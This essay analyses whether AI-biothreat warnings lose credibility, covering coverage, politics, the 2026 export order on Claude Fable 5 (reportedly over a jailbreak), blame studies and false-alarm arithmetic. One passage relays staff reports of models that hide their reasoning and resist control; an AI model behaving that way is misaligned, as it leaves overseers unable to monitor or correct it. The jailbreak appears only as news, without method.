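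Some writers avoided the choice. Honigsbaum, who writes about epidemics, said twice that he was in no position to judge. He described the risk as real but in some danger of being over-hyped, and noted that a disaster could still happen even though none has so far. Bayes' rule recommends treating an unconfirmed warning this way. If most reporters think as he does, premise 3 does not hold for them and premise 4 loses its support.

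Headlines are less careful than the articles beneath them. Lentzos and colleagues collected examples from the first wave of coverage, including a *Vox* headline warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". They thought such headlines, at a glance, gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated weapons within reach of anyone malicious. After a year without an attack, readers who remember that impression may distrust the scientists and companies behind the stories, who had mostly claimed much less.

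### What politicians did with the warnings

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the September report by demanding a law the day it appeared. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he objected that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, and he asked Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI. Casar accepted Anthropic's account of what had happened but did not trust the company to guard against such weapons. His case shows that the critics' argument conflates these two kinds of trust. A politician who believes a company is self-interested may for that reason take its admission of danger seriously and want to regulate it.

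The same article cites a poll that Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, published the day before Anthropic's report came out. In it, 68% of likely voters supported a proposal from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator exists. The result suggests that voters would not punish a politician for acting on warnings about AI, but it does not show how they would react to action on biological warnings.

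Government action on biology has been slower, but it has continued under both parties. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan proposed a similar requirement that July. Officials could easily have dropped the subject after the revocation, so the new proposal suggests they had not dismissed the warnings as hype.

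In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a policy that makes it harder to do dangerous gain-of-function experiments. Honigsbaum traces the policy to the COVID-19 pandemic and the suspicion that the virus escaped from a laboratory. AI companies' warnings may have contributed, but the policy would probably exist without them.

Legislation has lagged furthest. The open letter of June 2026 still called for Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, and in September Gounder pointed to gaps in screening and the lack of legal guardrails against misuse of chatbots. Three years of warnings had not produced a statute. Lost trust could explain the delay, but so could a crowded calendar, industry opposition or the absence of victims. In 2023 Matsakis compared AI-assisted biological weapons, which had killed nobody, with the home-made bombs that worried Congress in the 1990s, which had already killed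 hundreds of people when legislators took them up.

People who warned about AI-enabled biological weapons did not always propose measures that legislators could vote on, but that has begun to change. In August 2026, RAND published nine strategies against the various people who might use AI to make and release a biological weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised RAND's view of the risk as potentially catastrophic yet manageable. If legislators take up such proposals, their earlier inaction will look more like a lack of options than disbelief, as when mobile-home residents believed a tornado warning but had no shelter.

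### The order against Claude Fable 5

Some people fear that officials take such warnings too seriously. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and stated that its sister model, Mythos 5, could help well-resourced groups with biological weapons. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not comply without cutting off every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier (most advanced) AI model.

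The anonymous biologist whose essay Cremieux published argued that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself. Its chief executive had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and said that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. The biologist feared that Anthropic's claims about biology would produce the same result next, with heavy regulation of both AI and existing biotechnology at the expense of new medicines, but did not claim that the order itself was about biology.

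Public information about the order suggests that it was about computer security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It says the technique the company had seen exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes a post in which Sacks gave the government's side. He said that officials had received a warning about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Semafor also reports, from one unnamed source, that officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Neither side's account mentions biological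 weapons.

The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive raised it with the White House. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes discussions in which the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A senior official called the order a last resort. The officials believed the warning, prioritized it and acted on it within about a day, although Anthropic disputed the evidence and the public could not see it.

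The evidence behind the export-control order may have been poor. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who appears to be the only outside expert to have read the research behind the order. She said that it consisted largely of asking the models to repair flawed code and should never have triggered an export control. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in the same post, thought that months of hearing how uniquely dangerous such models are had made non-technical officials ready to ban them. If he is right, repeated warnings made the officials more responsive instead of tiring them, and a weak warning got a stronger response than it deserved. His explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

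Another explanation is political. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of Anthropic's models in warfare, and the company had sued. Anthropic had also lobbied against the administration's effort to override state AI laws. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners they approved, so a grudge against Anthropic is a less complete explanation.

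The order is thus poor evidence that biological warnings cause overreaction or that anyone believes them. It does show that officials can still act when they have a bad relationship with the source of a warning. They distrusted Anthropic's assurance that Fable was safe, and Sacks used the company's reputation for caution against it by accusing it of putting a product ahead of safety.

The biologist's essay contains a better example of lost credibility. Because Anthropic's biological risk tests are secret, the biologist examined a biology test that the company shares with applicants and found what looked like careless errors, such as a question about human tissue whose data came from mice. The biologist argues that outsiders therefore should not assume the secret tests are good. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since different people may have written the two tests. The biologist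 also admits to having checked only some of the questions, and the post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies. Still, trust can fall this way without any false alarm, which would make a later warning based on secret evidence less credible.

### How to find out whether trust has fallen

Neither of the surveys that reporters have cited tracked how much journalists or officials trust AI-biothreat warnings from one year to the next. The survey of national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens describe recorded belief in the danger at a single moment, and experts can believe in the danger while thinking that AI companies exaggerate it. The Data for Progress poll asked voters about a policy. Premise 4 therefore has not been measured directly among journalists and officials.

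Researchers could recruit legislative aides, agency officials and reporters and question them every six months. They would ask separately how likely an AI-assisted attack is, how honest and how competent each kind of warner is, and which earlier warnings the participants regard as false, true or unresolved. Answers to the last question would test premise 3 directly. The researchers would also record behaviour, such as whether an aide opened a briefing or a reporter called a second source.

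An experiment within the study could then separate the causes of disbelief, because each should produce a different pattern of responses. Participants would read a randomly assigned history of earlier warnings, and then all would receive the same new warning with good evidence attached.

| Cause of disbelief | What should weaken the response to the new warning |
|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Earlier warnings that investigators had shown to be false |
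| Unresolved warnings counted as false | Earlier warnings with no known outcome, about as much as false ones |
| Warning fatigue | A larger number of earlier warnings, including accurate ones |
| Commercial suspicion | A company as the source, even with no earlier warnings |
| Party politics | A source allied with the other party, even with no earlier warnings |

The difficulty is finding enough participants. If 60% of aides would normally open the evidence and a history of false alarms cut this to 50%, the researchers would need about 390 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the study would have to rely on their staff or show each person several invented cases.

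Researchers could do a cheaper version by using newspaper archives to compare how prominently reporters covered successive warnings, how often they quoted a sceptic, and whether they mentioned the warner's earlier claims. But the warnings have changed. The 2025 ratings described what a company could not rule out, whereas the September report described things that people had done. Even if the September report received heavier coverage, reporters might have lost trust in the warnings, with the better evidence outweighing that loss. To detect it, researchers would have to compare warnings with similar evidence, and there have been few such pairs since 2023.

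## The cost of staying silent and how to be believed without public proof

Researchers have yet to measure whether journalists and officials trust AI-biothreat warnings less than they once did. Even if trust hasn't fallen, a scientist who believes it has may keep a sound warning to herself. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* raises this worry about AI in general. Several people had asked its author whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. The author knew of nobody who had, but thought that rushing to deny it would concede that even one unfulfilled warning is shameful. The author suspects that people who see real risks stay quiet for fear of using up their movement's credibility before the next danger.

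### Why people hold warnings back

Scientists have professional reasons to be careful about issuing warnings. Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the catastrophic risks of a new technology are likely to be novel and rare, with little data, so anyone who raises one has to speculate. Colleagues may then disapprove of them both for predicting doom and for holding unconventional views, even though dismissing a true warning could be disastrous.

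*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, that tested how much fear of blame affects people's willingness to warn. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions if it emerged, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous, and assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12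 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Another study separated the probability of a danger from its size. It asked 539 American participants to imagine either a storm that would kill 100 million people but was only 1% likely, or one that would kill a million and was 99% likely, so the expected deaths were almost equal. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to hide their names when the storm was unlikely but deadlier (3.67 against 3.24). For both kinds of storm, 381 Chinese participants were more willing to pay than the Americans.

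Elected officials and AI researchers showed the same pattern. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Their readiness to sign the article averaged 3.87 out of 5 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. In a separate group, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than for warning of a likely, smaller harm (3.56 against 2.96).

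These differences are a matter of degree. On average, the policymakers leaned towards signing in both cases, and the people imagining themselves as virus experts leaned towards warning even under their own names. They were all describing what they would do, with no careers at stake.

The fear of blame is at least partly well founded, because people are prone to outcome bias and judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. For example, a bet that pays $10 if a die shows four and costs $1 otherwise is worth taking because it gains 83 cents on average, but someone who takes it will lose five times in six and may regret it. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger did not arrive. But by Bayes' rule, if someone warns of a 5% chance of danger and nothing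 happens, that should barely lower anyone's opinion of them.

Participants were also much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. The first people to warn about AI and biological weapons in 2023 made it easier for others to repeat the claim, and companies now issue such warnings several times a year. Fear of blame is more likely to silence someone with a new and specific concern, such as a virologist who thinks a particular design tool is dangerous. Wain-Hobson suspects that virologists' institutions vet every public remark.

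Concern for reputation may most inhibit the people whom listeners would most readily believe. Experiments by Marco Ottaviani, Salvatore Nunnari and Debrah Meloso support the idea that forecasters give inaccurate information to protect their reputations, according to *Newswise*. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a mathematical model of an adviser who recommends for or against a risky experiment. In the model, if a visible failure hurts a strong reputation much more than a success helps it, respected advisers need better evidence than unknown ones before recommending the experiment. The model does not cover warnings, but a false alarm is also a visible failure, so an eminent biologist might wait longer than a junior one before raising an alarm.

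### When a false alarm is worth the risk

Sometimes a warner should stay quiet, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows when. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. If false alarms did no lasting damage, a warning would pay whenever the probability of the danger, p, was above 1%. If 60% of listeners comply,

gain from warning = 0.6 × (100p − 1)

The threshold would stay at 1% if only 10% complied, because the costs and the benefits would shrink together.

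Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the same warner will later need to give a true warning, and that a false alarm today makes some listeners ignore it. Each of them then loses 99, which is the loss of 100 minus the cost of the precaution they skipped. If d is the share of listeners who are lost in this way,

cost of warning = (1 − p) × 0.2 × d × 99

where 1 − p is the chance that today's warning proves false. The warning is worth giving when the gain exceeds the cost. The last column repeats the calculation for precautions that prevent a loss of 1,000, both now and later.

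| Drop in later compliance after a false alarm | Warn above this probability (loss of 100) | Warn above this probability (loss of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 points | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 10 points | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 20 points | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With a loss of 100, an expert who sees a 5% chance of a new virus should therefore speak if a false alarm would lower later compliance by five points, and stay silent if it would lower it by 20. A tenfold larger loss cuts the threshold for speaking to a tenth when false alarms are harmless, but barely changes it when a false alarm lowers compliance by 20 points, because the later disaster that people would ignore is also ten times larger.

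People who expect AI to become more dangerous have a stronger reason to save their credibility for later warnings. If the chance of needing one is 50% instead of 20%, the threshold in the 20-point case rises from 7.1% to 15%.

The answer depends mostly on d, and the evidence suggests it is often small. Bolton and Katok's students lost about two points of compliance per false alarm when given only advice, and about one when they also saw a probability, which would put the threshold at 1.6% and 1.3% respectively. Lim and colleagues found no sign that residents with worse local false alarm records responded less to tornado warnings. But some of LeClerc's students abandoned their computer aid within a few nights, and a warner whose audience might do the same has to be much more careful.

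The calculation also counts only harm to listeners. Suppose a scientist expects a false alarm to lower compliance by five points, but also treats being blamed for it as a personal loss of 5 on the same scale. She would then speak only if the probability of the threat were above 10%, although her listeners would be better off if she spoke whenever it was above 2.6%. Between those two figures, a range that includes the 5% virus, her silence protects her but leaves them worse off.

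In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) analyse the same problem for weather forecasters, starting with the costs in the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering an alarm costs $60, while a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false. The villagers stopped coming when only about two in three were false, so perhaps his mistake was to overestimate how rational they were.

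Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on how readily the forecaster warns:

compliance = (warning threshold)^λ

λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. At λ = 0, everyone always complies. At λ = 0.2, a forecaster who warns whenever the chance is above 1% gets about 40% compliance, while one who waits for a 30% chance gets about 79%. If precautions cost 1% of the loss and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold at λ = 0.2 is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. At the time, the UK Met Office sent early warnings of severe weather only when the chance was above 60%. That threshold looks far too high on costs and losses alone, but makes more sense if forecasters expect false alarms to reduce compliance. Sawada and colleagues call the damage to later warnings an "implicit cost" of each false alarm.

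The gain from a higher warning threshold mostly disappears when the danger is rare, which weakens the case for AI companies to warn less. If users respond only to near certainty and forecasters are hardly ever that confident, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. AI-biothreat warnings fit those conditions better than weather forecasts do. A company that waited until it was 60% sure of an attack might never warn anyone.

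Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to give probabilities. A forecaster who gives a plain yes or no has to guess how burdensome precautions are for the listener and how many false alarms the listener will tolerate.

### Stating the probability

Caviola and colleagues tested this remedy in their ninth study. When a danger failed to appear, people found the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warner had said at the outset how unlikely it was. The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study also trusted and followed advice more when they saw the chance of frost. Stating a probability therefore reduces d, the loss in the calculation above. If it cut that loss from 20 points to 10, the threshold would fall from 7.1% to 4.2%, and the expert who sees a 5% chance of a virus could issue a warning.

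The remedy would also work for a company that was bluffing, because if the reasons for a 5% forecast are secret, the number is as hard to check as the evidence behind it. A company with no good grounds could say 5% and get the same protection from blame as one that had done careful tests.

A stated probability can also invite ridicule. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harm that forecasts can do, said that even when high uncertainty is appropriate, someone could point to it as proof that public health officials do not know what is going on.

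Another reason for companies to say "we cannot rule it out" instead of giving a probability is that critics can multiply a probability by the size of the harm. Physicists faced this problem before AI companies did. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how people questioned the safety of the RHIC, a particle collider in New York, and physicists responded with estimates of the probability of disaster. Critics could multiply even a tiny probability by the loss of the whole planet and conclude that the experiment was not worthwhile. When the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, raised the same fears, physicists kept numbers out of the debate, and CERN officials had instructions to say that the probability was zero. If an AI company announced a 1% chance that its model would help cause an outbreak killing a million people, critics would calculate 10,000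 expected deaths and ask why the model was on sale.

### Forecasts that come due soon

A number can be checked when it belongs to a series of forecasts with near dates. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, studied the opposite practice in predictions of climate catastrophe since 1970. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the 79 predictions had passed their dates by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. The 11 predictions from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. AI-biothreat warnings may be starting to look similar, with a horizon of two to three years in both 2023 and 2026.

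Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed predictions can undermine trust in sound science, but they studied forecasts rather than audiences and did not measure any loss of trust. They did find that forecasts omitting uncertainty turned up more search results, and that non-scientists omitted it far more often than scientists. A careful AI researcher may therefore get less attention than a careless one and share the blame when the careless one is wrong. One of the interviewed forecasters also feared that people would distrust all forecasts because some had failed.

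Rode and Fischbeck recommend making modest predictions regularly. "If you want people to believe big predictions," Rode says, "you first need to convince them that you can make little predictions." They also want forecasters to keep an event separate from its consequences. A scientist may be right about the rise in sea level and wrong about the flooding, because people build defences. For AI and biology, that would mean forecasting what a model can do without forecasting an attack. A company might predict, for example, that 15% of novices using next year's chatbot will complete the laboratory workflow that Active Site tested, compared with 7% of novices with only the internet. Such a prediction gives no help to an attacker, comes due within months and can be proved wrong by an independent laboratory. But the trial would be expensive, because it would need about 240 people in each group to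 have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly three times as many in total as Active Site recruited.

A good record on small questions may not show who is right about the large one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both subject experts and forecasters with excellent records, about short-term and long-term dangers to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with how large people thought the long-term risks were.

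The scoring can also reward people who never warn. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then did not happen. If a warner correctly gives 20 separate dangers a 5% chance each, there is a 36% chance that none happens, and a sceptic who said zero every time would then score better.

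Questions about what AI can do were a better test because the answers changed quickly. On average, the experienced forecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that occurred on four measures, and the subject experts had given 24.6%. The forecasters had put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. On these questions, the people who expected little change lost credibility. This is another reason for AI companies to stake their records on predicting capabilities, where a warning can be confirmed within a year, rather than attacks.

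### Reviewers with full access

Some evidence is too dangerous to use in a public forecast. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to handle such evidence in the reports that companies publish about new models. It provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It recommends that companies leave hazardous details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government's AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. Several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The public would benefit more from the institutes' published statements.

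In the earlier example, an endorsement from a reviewer who endorsed 80% of real cases and 20% of empty ones raised a listener's belief from 27% to 60%. The gain depends heavily on the reviewer's temperament. An endorsement from a reviewer inclined to see danger, who endorses 95% of real cases and half of the empty ones, raises belief only to 42%. One from a sceptic who endorses just half of the real cases and 5% of the empty ones raises it to 79%. To be believed, a company should therefore ask for reviews from the critics who are least likely to endorse its warning.

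The reviewers companies can easily invite often have similar backgrounds. The press named two reviewers of Anthropic's September 2026 report, both former officials, and people with security backgrounds tended to see more danger in its cases than academics did. If two reviewers would always agree, the second endorsement adds no evidence. If they judge independently, a second endorsement as reliable as the first would raise belief in the warning from 60% to 86%.

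Money and careers also connect the reviewers to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised money to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study showing that chatbots help novices with desk-based biology, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes building up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks before she joined RAND, where she works on safeguards against such risks. Such moves are normal in a small field and do not make anyone's findings wrong, but they do mean that many potential reviewers already take the danger seriously and that some may hope to work for the companies they review.

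Outside reviewers who check only for concealed danger would miss an exaggerated warning. McCaslin and colleagues justify outside scrutiny by citing companies that hid harm, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx. An AI company that warns about its own model might instead overstate the danger. The STREAM checklist covers how fully a company reports its tests but not whether the tests are any good, so a reviewer could confirm that a report is complete without confirming that the model is dangerous. STREAM also requires companies to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean, which could help. A dissenting virologist's paragraph in a system card would give readers some idea of how the evidence looks to someone with a different background.

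### Tests and thresholds fixed in advance

Some of STREAM's other requirements limit the company's freedom to interpret its own results. The company should report which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability, which would rule it out, and what would prove the company's conclusion wrong. It should also report whether it registered these conditions before testing, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release, because companies often run tests under intense commercial pressure.

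Registration makes it harder to issue a warning without grounds. In the earlier example, a company without real evidence would still warn 60% of the time, so a warning raised the listener's belief only from 20% to 27%. If fixed thresholds cut that 60% to 20%, the same warning would raise the belief to 53%, even without a reviewer. The 1976 swine flu campaign had no such threshold and went on for weeks without any sign of the virus.

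Companies write the thresholds themselves and can set them so that either result suits them. Outsiders also cannot score a company that adds safeguards without declaring a threshold crossed, as happened with the precautionary ratings of 2025. A fixed rule would need a third category for inconclusive results, with a date by which the company must test again. It would also help if companies deposited the questions and pass marks with a reviewer before testing, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether a company changed a secret test after seeing the answers.

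Medicine and the social sciences have adopted comparable standards and, according to McCaslin and colleagues, benefited from them. But the standards mainly help scientists judge one another's work. A legislator is unlikely to read a registration and would need a reviewer or reporter to say whether the company kept to it.

### Closed briefings and anonymous warnings

A warner can also show the evidence to a few people who can act on it. Rocco Casagrande did this with his test tubes in 2023. The approach suits officials who want to know the type and place of a threat before they spend money, as state authorities did during the terrorism alerts. A private briefing avoids most of the harm of a public false alarm because few people hear of it.

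Private warnings also exclude the people who would object. Officials suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 after a private warning that an outside specialist later judged too weak to justify the order. If someone like her had been in the room, the officials could have heard the objection before they acted. For biological claims, a company could brief a sceptical microbiologist with the necessary clearance alongside legislators from both parties. The public would still have to rely on what those people said afterwards, and many would hesitate to do so because of the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

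Caviola and colleagues recommend that institutions publish experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, and perhaps the type of organisation each works for, but conceal their names. They also suggest that institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones. An expert who answers a routine question is less open to blame than one who raises an alarm unprompted.

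Something like the first idea already happens through the press. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, who mostly complained about models that hide their reasoning and resist control. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. He had a point, because listeners use a name to judge what a person knows and stands to gain, and when the evidence is also secret, they have almost nothing left to judge. An institution could check the experts' credentials, but anonymity would still protect careless warners from blame as well as careful ones.

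### Explaining what went wrong

Mackie recommends that warners publish an explanation after a false alarm. He distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and notes that warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act early. An explanation may therefore do more to protect a company's credibility after its first false alarm than after several.

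The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its tournament is a good model because it gives figures for its forecasters' errors in both directions, so readers can see that the errors do not all favor one cause. The forecasters underestimated AI but were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

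An AI company could do the same for its biological warnings without revealing anything hazardous. After the Active Site trial, Anthropic could have listed its earlier statements and said which ones the result weakened, which ones it did not affect because they were about skilled users, and how much the company's own estimate had changed. That would have made it harder to mistake a later statement about experts for a retraction of an earlier one about novices. If it is still unclear whether a warning was right, the company could say so and name the study that would settle it.

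A company could still admit only the mistakes that do it no harm, and readers who distrust it will expect that. Outcome bias makes the problem worse, because the reasons a company gives after a failed warning look like excuses even when they are true. If the company wants people to judge the warning by what it knew at the time, it needs to have given its reasoning to an outside reviewer before anyone knew the outcome.
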